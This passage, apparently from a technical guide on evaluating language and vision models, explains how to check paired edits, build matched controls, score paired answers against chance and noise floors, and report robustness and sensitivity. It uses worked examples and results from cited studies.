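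The simplest defense against false documents is to ask the question again without them and use the image-only answer if the two answers differ. This raised InternVL3's accuracy from 54% to 73% when the document was false. When the document was true and the image was heavily blurred, the same rule cut accuracy from 97% to 44%.

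## Checking that each edit does only what it should

A test with pairs assumes that each edit changed or preserved the correct answer as the tester intended, and did nothing else that would affect a model. When this assumption is wrong, a good model can score as badly as a bad one.

| Fault in the pairs | What the scores would suggest | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A supposedly answer-preserving edit changes the answer | A correct model makes unwarranted changes | People or a program answer both versions |
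| A supposedly answer-changing edit preserves the answer | A correct model fails to update | The same |
| The edit also makes the input longer, odder or harder | The model reacts to the edited fact | A control edit of the same size and kind |
| The model has seen the original but not the variant | The edit itself lowers accuracy | Pairs built from new originals |

### Is the answer key right?

If 10% of the edits in a robustness test change the correct answer without the tester noticing, a perfect model will appear to change its answer wrongly in 10% of pairs. Several strong models giving the same "wrong" answer is a warning sign. They may share a mistake, but the tester should recheck the answer key.

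A program that calculates the answer to both versions, as in most of VisualFLIP, provides the safest key. When a language model writes the edits, the tester needs other checks. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 5,673 variants of the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of edit were meant to preserve the answer, and a seventh made the question unanswerable. Depending on the kind of edit, a variant had to pass up to three checks:

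1. A program checks that the numbers needed for the answer are still there.
2. A language model checks that the new text implies the original.
3. A language model acting as a judge checks the meaning, for example that an added sentence is irrelevant or that an unanswerable question really has no answer.

In total, 4,473 variants (79%) passed. The second check would miss an added sentence such as "The neighbour then gives Mark 7 trees", which only the judge could catch. The new text would still imply everything in the original and contain both its numbers, but the answer would be 32 instead of 25.

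Nobody compared the judge's decisions with people's, which Golsefid acknowledges as a limitation. This matters most for the unanswerable questions, because their answer key relies on the judge's decision that they can't be answered. Three of the four models tested recognised only 7 to 8% of the questions with an impossible premise, and typically did the arithmetic instead. If the judge had wrongly called a solvable problem impossible, doing the arithmetic would have been correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also graded the responses to these questions.

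In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead paid online workers to check GPT-4o's edits to texts for four language tasks. The workers first judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested change and produced a sensible text. The share that passed ranged from 50%, for edits that added a prefix or suffix to a word, to 93%, for rewriting in a casual style. Workers then labelled edited texts from scratch.

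The second stage was necessary because the type of edit doesn't determine whether the answer changes. In one task, the models had to rate sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and negation changed the correct label for 53% of the sentences. A perfect model would have scored 47% on the negated sentences with the old labels and 53% with every label reversed. In another task, the models had to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "Rice beat Texas, even though they were the best team", "they" means Texas, but if Rice did *not* beat Texas, "they" means Rice. Negation changed the answer in 49% of these cases.

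The workers often disagreed. For the negated film sentences, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Otmakhova and colleagues used the majority label, which keeps disputed items in the test. Dropping those items makes the labels more reliable, but the results then apply only to clear cases, so a tester should report how many items they dropped.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applies a version of this filter to medical advice. It compares models' accuracy before and after a change of style, using only cases where clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of the questions still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text had an uncertain tone. The study calls the remaining loss a conservative lower bound on the effect of surface features. That is too strong, because the majority verdict can stay the same even when an edit changes the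 content. If five clinicians agreed before the edit and only three did afterwards, the case would still pass, although the edit had evidently made the case less clear.

Language models are cheaper than people as judges of edits, but they need checking too. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as a review's sentiment from a model's internal state. Klein gave two judge models each original text and its edited version in random order, without indicating which was edited or what the edit was supposed to change. Klein tested the judges on planted errors and required both to approve an edit. The same checks would work in tests of a model's answers.

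In the four main settings, the judges accepted 41 to 93% of the edits. The lowest figure was for restaurant reviews edited by people. According to human labels, these edits had changed only the intended opinion, so either careful human edits often have side effects or the judges rejected many good ones. Agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate. When two language models rechecked the accepted edits that added or removed a negation, they found fault with 12 to 22% of them. In a pilot, the judges had missed real changes of this kind, so Klein used a list of negation words to check for them. A tester should use a judge only for what a program can't check.

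### Side effects of an edit

Even when the answer key is correct, an edit can change the length or style of a text, the difficulty of a question (as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did), or the quality of an image.

An edit can also make a task easier, especially for the model that wrote it. One task in *FLUKE* was to find the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. GPT-4o often did better on sentences it had edited, but the other models didn't. Otmakhova and colleagues suggest that the original names stood out once GPT-4o had rewritten the words around them. A tester can detect this by including models that didn't write any of the edits.

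Generated images need especially careful checking. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used Gemini to edit pictures so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by giving a peacock three legs. Two people answered the question about each picture without knowing the intended answer. The paper kept a picture only if both gave the intended answer and found the image clear and realistic enough.

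| What the edit changed | Candidates | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Color of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

Some of the rejected pictures showed the wrong thing and others were blurred or ambiguous, but the counts don't separate these faults. Without the check, nearly two-thirds of the leg-counting edits would have been unsuitable for testing a model.

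Edited pictures that pass may still look artificial, and a model might do worse on them for that reason. The researchers therefore had Gemini generate or reproduce the unedited pictures too, and put them through the same human checks. This removes most of the difference in how the two sets were made, but some edited pictures went through Gemini twice because it made them by altering pictures it had already generated.

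Another side effect of the edits to direction was that all the edited objects faced up or down, while none of the unedited ones did. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 93.3% on the unedited pictures and 45.9% on the edited ones. We can't tell from this gap whether the model relied on each object's usual pose or was worse at recognising "up" and "down". It scored 78.2% on abstract shapes with the same six possible directions, so it was at least able to use those answers.

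### Matched controls

A *matched control* is an edit of the same size and kind as the one being tested, but it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Suppose Mark's problem mentions that he is 40 years old. If the edit being tested changes the number of new trees from 13 to 30, a matched control could change his age from 40 to 57. Both edits replace one two-digit number with another, but only the first changes the correct answer. If a model changes its answer equally often after both edits, those changes alone are no evidence that it is using the number of trees.

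For edits that don't have such a natural counterpart, Yang and colleagues use paraphrases as controls. They measure what share of the text's tokens the edit changed and ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they take the closest one that doesn't exceed the target, so that the control never changes more tokens than the edit.

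They used this method to revisit MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that a patient's gender and style of writing influenced models more than they influenced doctors. With 100 cases and two Llama models, they ran 120 statistical tests of whether edits to gender or style had more effect than matched paraphrases. Only five tests were significant, all for the smaller model and an edit that added expressive language, such as exclamations and "really".

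Rerunning the original prompt would have been a weaker control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than rerunning did, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the edit was compared with paraphrases.

A control that is too strict could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tested the method on cases where they knew what to expect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, which was 84 percentage points more than after paraphrases. When they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, four of five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline.

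The gender question shows only that the method can detect a very large effect. With 100 cases and a strict significance threshold to correct for multiple tests, it could miss a moderate one. Some paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, which would make the control more disruptive than it should be. The 115 nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence that gender and style have no effect of their own.

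The control has to be neutral as well as the right size. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tests whether the framing of an event affects a model's output, and uses small swaps as controls, such as "said" for "stated", "Monday" for "Tuesday" and "two" for "three". Swapping numbers is risky in reports of conflict, because the number might be a count of deaths. Synonyms are safer, but replacing a few words may be too small a change to match a rewritten sentence.

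### Narrow sets of edits

A set of edits can be too narrow even if every pair passes these checks. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He sorted the language inference edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from paid workers. Of about 6,900 edits, 2,760 replaced a short phrase and 1,568 replaced individual words, but only 344 changed a quantity and 200 a negation. An overall score on such a set is weak evidence of how a model handles negation.

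To test whether training on one type of edit helps with others, Joshi and He trained copies of RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples each. A copy trained on pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that type but 55.0% on pairs that differed by a negation. A copy trained on ordinary examples scored 74.9% and 69.3%. Training on insertions therefore made the model better on insertions but worse on negations than training on ordinary examples did. A model that does well on a test containing only insertions could likewise do badly on one that contains negations.

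Human edits can also introduce new clues or strengthen old ones. Hypotheses with words like "not" were already more likely to contradict their premises, and the workers' edits made this pattern stronger. On examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, models trained with the edits scored 55.7%, while models trained on ordinary examples scored 63.3%.

A tester can guard against both problems by setting a quota and reporting a separate score for each type of edit, and by making edits in both directions. If half the pairs add "not" and the other half remove it, the word no longer shows which version was edited. The tester can also train a simple classifier on the edited texts with the deciding facts removed. If the classifier still predicts the answers, the edits have added some other feature that reveals them.

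### Familiar originals

A model that has memorized the original problem may do worse on a variant only because it can no longer recall the answer. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that the edit itself confuses the model.

To separate the effects, a tester can write new problems of the same kind and apply the same edits to both sets. These figures are invented:

| | Originals | Variants | Drop |
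|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| New problems | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

The three-point drop on the new problems can't come from lost recall, so it estimates the effect of the edit. If the two sets were equally hard before the edit, the other nine points of the drop on public problems probably reflect familiarity. Having people solve both sets is one way to check that they were equally hard.

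Golsefid cites a 2024 re-test in which Hugh Zhang and colleagues used newly written school problems and attributed part of the drop on altered benchmarks to memorization. Golsefid's variants all come from public problems, so memorization may affect those results too.

Comparing older and newer benchmarks, as Zhao and colleagues did with their reversed problems, takes less work, but benchmarks also differ in ways other than age. Programs can generate any number of new originals, although a familiar template may still help a model.

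Language models can also write new originals. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 moral cases for *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them. No model could have memorized these cases, but GPT-5.4 was also one of the eight models tested, and it may have found its own writing easier to interpret. Once a tester publishes new problems, later models could memorize them.

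### Questions without an answer key

Moral cases have no agreed correct answer, so the moral sensitivity study tested whether models listed similar moral considerations before and after irrelevant details were added. Because this test works only if the details are irrelevant, two experts reviewed them in 30 of the cases and agreed almost completely that they were.

The researchers then converted each model's two lists to vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. To see what counts as a low score, they also compared each model's responses to 500 pairs of unrelated cases. These averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while responses to the same case with and without the additions averaged 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model scored at or below 0.61, the average for unrelated cases, in several conditions, so the measure can detect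 failures.

Still, responses to the original and edited cases could easily be more alike than responses to unrelated cases even if the model dropped one important consideration after the edit. A stricter test would compare the scores with the similarity between repeated responses to the same unedited case.

Sensitivity is harder to test without an answer key, but the tester can sometimes predict which way a response should move. Greiche and colleagues did this with their hospital manager, comparing a regional world, where one supply arrangement covers both hospitals, with a local world, where each hospital has its own. They predicted before the test that models would be more willing to send supplies in the regional world.

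They combined the two worlds with five kinds of context and four surface forms: standard prose, bullet points, a table and reworded prose. This made 40 prompts, which they ran ten times each on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect of the world is the probability of sending supplies in the regional world minus that in the local one, averaged over the four forms. The effect of form is the average gap between the standard prose and each of the other three forms. An ideal model would have a clearly positive effect of the world and an effect of form near zero. The results are in percentage points:

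| Added context | Sol: world | Sol: form | Terra: world | Terra: form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 34.1 | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| Irrelevant office details | 6.7 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 15.4 |
| General facts about the manager's job | 51.1 | 27.9 | −2.1 | 30.6 |
| The procedure that applies | 85.9 | 3.7 | 57.2 | 13.2 |
| The procedure and a duty to follow it | 92.0 | 3.9 | 77.1 | 15.0 |

Irrelevant office details made Sol's answers less dependent on the form of the input, but also left them almost unaffected by the facts. On a test of robustness alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

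Terra's 15.0 in the last row averages one large effect with several near zero. In the local world, its probability of sending supplies was 89.9% with the reworded prose and at most 0.9% with every other form. In the regional world, the probability was at least 99.9% with every form. The average also depends on which form is the reference. If the researchers had compared the other forms with the reworded prose, the same probabilities would have given an effect of about 45 points.

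The predicted direction is an expectation about behavior, not a fact like the sum of 12 and 13. Both worlds had the same payoffs, and in any single round a manager earned more points by keeping the supplies, whatever the other manager did. A model that kept them in both worlds would be following a defensible strategy, but the test would show no effect of the world.

The two most successful contexts also gave more detail about how the worlds differed. The models may have responded to this extra emphasis rather than to a better understanding of the manager's role. The pilot covered only one decision and two models from the same family, so the pattern might differ for other decisions or models.

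A model's response can also be in the right direction but the wrong size. A model that always sends supplies in one world and never in the other gets the highest score, even if people would be only slightly more willing to send them in the first world than in the second. Greiche and colleagues suggest collecting human decisions in the same settings to find out what size of response is plausible.

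## Scoring paired answers and allowing for random variation

Comparing average accuracy before and after an edit discards most of the information in the pairs, because it doesn't show which questions the model got right each time. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so some answers that change after an edit would have changed without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 original questions and makes one answer-changing and one answer-preserving edit of each. A model gets 80 of the originals right. These are its invented results on the edited versions:

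| Edit and original answer | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing, original right (80) | 56 | 24 (16 repeat the old answer, 8 give another wrong one) |
| Answer-changing, original wrong (20) | 14 | 6 |
| Answer-preserving, original right (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Answer-preserving, original wrong (20) | 6 | 14 |

The model got both versions right in 56 of the 100 answer-changing pairs, so its pair accuracy is 56%. Of the 80 pairs where it got the original right, it updated correctly on 56 (70%), kept its original answer on 16 (20%) and switched to a different wrong answer on 8 (10%).

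The 70% is closer to what sensitivity means, because pair accuracy also falls when a model can't answer the original. But it covers a different set of questions for each model, and a weak model may be scored only on a few easy ones. A tester who compares models therefore needs both figures. (VisualFLIP's Collapse Rate uses a third set, since it includes pairs where only the edited version is right.)

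The number of answer options affects how to interpret the errors. On yes/no questions, a model that answered the original correctly can only get the edited version wrong by repeating its old answer. With four options, the old answer is one of three wrong ones, so a model that picked among the wrong answers at random would repeat it in a third of its errors. Here the model repeated it in 16 of 24 errors, or two-thirds, which suggests that it was biased toward its old answer.

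After the answer-preserving edits, the model gets 72 + 6 = 78 questions right, a net loss of 2 points. But 8 questions went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, so 14 results changed. *TIVS* (2026), a study of changes to the data that models compute from images, states the general rule that the change in the number of correct answers is the gains minus the losses, while the number of changed results is the gains plus the losses.

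On yes/no questions, those 14 are the only answers that changed. With more options, the model may also have switched from one wrong answer to another on some of the 14 questions it got wrong both times, so between 14 and 28 answers changed and between 72% and 86% stayed the same. To find the exact number, the tester has to compare the answers themselves and not only the marks.

Changes that nearly cancel also occur in practice. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person in the line was in front of another. When they added statements about unrelated people, GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong in 14.8% of pairs and from wrong to right in 14.6%. Its accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, although the correctness of its answers changed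 in 29.4% of pairs.

A ratio of two accuracies misses such changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy after the rewording by accuracy before it. In the worked example this gives 78/80, or 97.5%. They cap the ratio at 1, so a model that gained accuracy would get a perfect score however many of its answers had changed.

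### What two accuracies reveal about the pairs

Many papers publish only the accuracy on the original questions and the accuracy on the edited ones. These two numbers limit the pair accuracy without fixing it. In the worked example, the model is right on 80% of the originals and on 56 + 14 = 70% of the answer-changing versions. It can't get both versions right in more than 70% of the pairs. It makes 20 errors on the originals and 30 on the edited versions, which can spoil at most 50 pairs, so at least 50% must be right both times. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b*,

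max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(a, b).

Jiang and Zhai prove that every value in this range is possible. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, pair accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, as in the example. It is higher than that when the same questions are hard for the model in both versions, and lower when the model tends to give both versions the same answer, as the parser did on Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets.

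The range is narrow for strong models and can be very wide for weaker ones. In MATH-Perturb, o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems and 78.5% after the hard edits, so it must have solved both versions of 73 to 79% of the problems. GPT-4o scored 67.0% and 39.4%, so it could have solved both versions of anywhere from 6 to 39%.

The same reasoning applies to answer-preserving edits. The share of questions whose answers change between right and wrong is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the pair accuracy. Accuracies of 80% and 78% could therefore mean anywhere from 2 to 42 changes per 100 questions.

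*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives a related limit for tests that show each multiple-choice question with its options in several orders. If a model's choice changes between orders, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so high accuracy alone guarantees some robustness. For example, a model that averages 95% accuracy over four orders can change its choice on at most 20% of the questions.

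A model that answers every version correctly meets both criteria for the edits tested, because it must have moved to the new answer whenever the correct answer changed and kept the old one whenever it did not. Measuring sensitivity and robustness then adds nothing. It adds little when accuracy is 99% on both versions, because at least 98% of the pairs must have both answers right. The two criteria help describe a model's errors, such as whether it repeated its old answer or was distracted by an irrelevant detail. A perfect score on the *originals* guarantees neither criterion, since all three responders to Mark's problem had one.

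### Chance levels

A pair score also needs to be compared with the score a model could get without using the relevant facts. The next table assumes that each possible answer is correct equally often and that a guessing model picks at random for each version.

| | "Always yes", yes/no questions | Guessing, yes/no questions | Guessing, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |
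| Pair accuracy, answer-changing edits | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| Pair accuracy, answer-preserving edits | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Answer differs after any edit | 0% | 50% | 75% |

A model that always answers "yes" gets exactly one version of each answer-changing pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. The last row shows why counting changed answers is a poor way to judge sensitivity, since a model that guesses among four options changes its answer on 75% of pairs.

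*MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that take images, adopted such pairs early. It includes two questions about each image, one answered by "yes" and the other by "no", and reports both ordinary accuracy and "accuracy+", the share of images for which both answers are right. *NaturalBench* (2024) is stricter, awarding a point only if a model correctly answers two questions about each of two images. A version of GPT-3.5 that never saw the images did no better than chance on this measure, even after training on the questions and answers.

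In *NaturalBench*, models got one question right for both images less often than they got both questions right for one image. This may be because a model that ignores the images and gives the same answer each time a question is asked always fails the first test but can pass the second by luck. *HallusionBench* (2023) has a measure similar to the first test, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of its image.

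Looking at the two answers together can also show what kind of mistake a model makes. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models about two opposing claims for the same image, such as that a cup is to the left of a bowl and that it is to the right. A model that says "yes" to both may just tend to agree. One that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one may have confused left and right.

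When a paper reports separate accuracies for questions with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no", the lower figure is more useful, which is why *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses it. A model that scores 95% on the first group and 45% on the second averages 70%, but if the questions form answer-changing pairs, its pair accuracy must be between 40% and 45%.

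### Two runs of the same question

Language models usually pick each piece of their output at random, according to the probabilities they have calculated. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a certain question correctly on any run. Two runs disagree in correctness if the first is right and the second wrong, or the reverse, which happens with probability

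p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.9 this probability is 18%, and at p = 0.5 it is 50%. It is zero only if the model is always right or always wrong. The average of these probabilities over all the questions is the *noise floor*, the apparent change that random sampling produces when the questions are unedited.

Testers can't calculate the noise floor from accuracy alone, so they have to measure it by running the unedited questions more than once. A model with 90% accuracy may have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, which gives a floor of 18%, or it may always get the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong, which gives a floor of zero.

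In the worked example, the answer-preserving edits may have had no effect. Suppose the model always gets 66 of the 100 questions right, always gets 6 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 28. It will average 80%. Between two runs of the *unedited* questions, about 7 answers will change from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, almost the same as the 8 and 6 that changed after the edits.

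This model would keep only about 73 of its 80 correct answers on a second run, because some of the 80 were lucky. Any score that covers only the questions a model first answered correctly has this problem. A tester can avoid it by using one set of runs to select the questions and a separate set to measure the effect of the edit.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at this setting. In each task, a model had to call the right software function with the right inputs. Correctness varied between runs on 0.7% of the tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

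Chen and colleagues then made small changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy barely changed, but the model succeeded on different tasks. They report that these changes had 11 to 58 times as much effect as a rerun. This ratio is misleading because it compares how much single answers varied after a prompt change with how much 150-task averages varied between reruns. If the results are independent, an average of 150 varies about one-twelfth as much as a single result.

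Their published figures allow a fairer comparison, using the share of answers that changed between right and wrong:

| Model | Between two reruns | Between two versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | 0.9 to 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1.0% | 0.3 to 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1.2% | 2.7 to 4.4% |

Harmless changes to the prompt clearly mattered more than reruns for two of the models, but not for Llama 3.3 70B.

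Results at temperature zero also apply only to that setting, and many people use models at higher temperatures. Evaluators can instead run each question several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation caused by randomness in a model's answers from variation caused by which questions are in the test. Averaging reduces only the variation in answers, but this was usually the larger of the two when Wang compared models at common temperature settings.

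Pairing also helps, because it removes differences in difficulty that affect both sides of a comparison. Wang considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the benchmark HumanEval. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, Wang estimates that the models' scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging over many runs reduces this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model's answers to original and edited questions.

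Reruns don't replace matched controls, such as the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used, because they measure only randomness.

### The Illusion of Robustness

In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions to test how much change average accuracy can hide (*The Illusion of Robustness*). They made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm", leaving out strings that are common in English. They used these words to produce ten texts of 10,000 tokens each.

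The questions came from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is meant to challenge experts, and SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers. The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. They asked eight models each question 20 times on its own and twice after each of the ten texts. Six models ran without reasoning, and the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

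For each question *i*, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the meaningless texts minus its accuracy without them. The first of the study's two measures averages the size of these changes over all N questions, whatever their direction:

Instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

If accuracy rises from 50% to 80% on one question and falls from 80% to 50% on another, the average change is zero but Instability is 30 points. The second measure covers only the *m* questions with the largest losses, here the worst tenth:

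Worst-tail Degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over those *m* questions.

Both measures would be above zero even if the texts had no effect. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 8 points on average through chance alone, and absolute differences don't cancel out across questions. Picking the worst tenth also tends to select questions where the model did badly by chance.

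To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which they drew all the answers from the runs without added text, including those treated as answers with added text. They then subtracted each measure's simulated average from its raw value. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced Instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and Worst-tail Degradation from 20.6 to 10.0, so about half of each raw figure was noise.

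The table gives the corrected results in percentage points, apart from the first column, which is a percentage. WTD stands for Worst-tail Degradation.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Instability | WTD | WTD on GPQA | WTD on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 21.7 | 7.4 |
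| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 7.7 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The direction of the change varied by model. Mistral Large 3 mostly lost accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from meaningless text.

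Worst-tail Degradation was generally lower on HLE, at 3.3 to 18.8 points. This is weak evidence of robustness, because most of the models had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of the questions right without any added text.

Subtracting an average noise floor is a rough correction, so the researchers also tried a cleaner one. They used half of the runs to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure how much accuracy fell on them. GPT-5.4's loss on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points, slightly more than in the table. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for all eight models on all four benchmarks, so chance can't explain the effect.

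One of GPT-5.4's errors was on the question "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". In one response without the added text, it began with the wrong option, 19, then calculated 20 and corrected itself. In one response with the text, it again began with 19 but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that the text introduced on MMLU-Pro, while almost all of the new errors on SimpleQA were false facts.

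The affected questions differed from model to model, so a tester can't find one model's fragile questions by testing another. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Noisy measurements can hide a correlation, so the researchers split each model's runs in half and correlated the changes in the two halves. These correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

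Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions would change either, but a model's own uncertainty did to some extent. GPT-5.4's changes tended to be larger on questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text. The correlation was 0.66 when the researchers used the same runs to measure both uncertainty and change, but 0.21 when they used separate runs. Much of the 0.66 came from noise shared by the two measurements. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

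Meaningless words are an artificial test, but webpages, random tokens and earlier questions with their answers also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable. The different types of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 between types on MMLU-Pro. Even ten tokens of meaningless words had some effect, so length mattered less than one might expect.

Reasoning helped more. Prompting GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its Worst-tail Degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A low level of reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much more stable, though raising the level from medium to high did not reduce its Worst-tail Degradation further. The main results therefore probably overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer, as the strongest ones now usually do.

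Training a basic language model to be an assistant can make the problem worse. In Gemma 4 12B, this training raised accuracy on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised Worst-tail Degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Some of the increase in degradation may be because the trained model had more correct answers to lose.

Both measures concern robustness only. They also track whether answers are right, so they miss a switch from one wrong answer to another.

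### What to report

A tester should report a rate for each criterion, along with the accuracy on each version and the noise floor. The sensitivity rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model updated correctly. The robustness rate is the share of answers that stayed the same after an edit that preserves the correct answer. It is also useful to report how many pairs the model got wrong both times, because two matching wrong answers look like robustness.

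Each rate needs a confidence interval, and the usual formulas make that interval too narrow if several results come from the same question. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. If its ten answers to each question are always all right or all wrong, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 4 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.3.

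*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions. In the worked example, the tester would draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping every version and run of each question together, then recalculate the scores. The tester would repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Ma and colleagues do the same with images, keeping all the prompts about an image or pair of images together.

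In the worked example, the interval would be roughly 60 to 80% for correct updating and −9 to +5 points for the change in accuracy after answer-preserving edits. If the tester ignored the pairing, the second interval would widen to about −13 to +9 points. A 100-question test can reveal large failures but not small differences between models.

The two rates should stay separate, because different models can get the same combined score. An average of sensitivity and robustness gives 50% to a model that never changes its answer, and also to one that updates correctly in half the cases where it should and keeps its answer in half the cases where it should. *MME* adds its two accuracies, which gives 50 points out of 200 to a model that always says "yes" and 75 to one that guesses.

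Ok and colleagues prove that one common score for bias in multiple-choice tests is the product of two factors. The score measures how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the answer letters when each option appears equally often under each letter. The first factor is the share of questions on which reordering the options changes the model's choice. The second is how strongly the answers to those questions favour particular letters. A model with factors of 0.40 and 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one with factors of 0.10 and 0.20, although the first changes its choice on four times as many questions.

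In tests of 41 models, correcting for a preference for certain letters made the answers less lopsided but hardly reduced the number of questions on which the choice changed with the order of the options. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse reduced that number by about a third. But some of the improvement came from models choosing the same wrong option every time, so Ok and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside both factors.

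## Whether improving one criterion harms the other

A developer who trains a model to ignore irrelevant edits may also teach it to ignore relevant ones. Something like this happened to Alpaca, which was more robust but less sensitive than the LLaMA model it came from. The best-known argument that such losses are unavoidable comes from research on image classifiers, and it depends on how developers decide which edits are small.

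### The argument for a conflict

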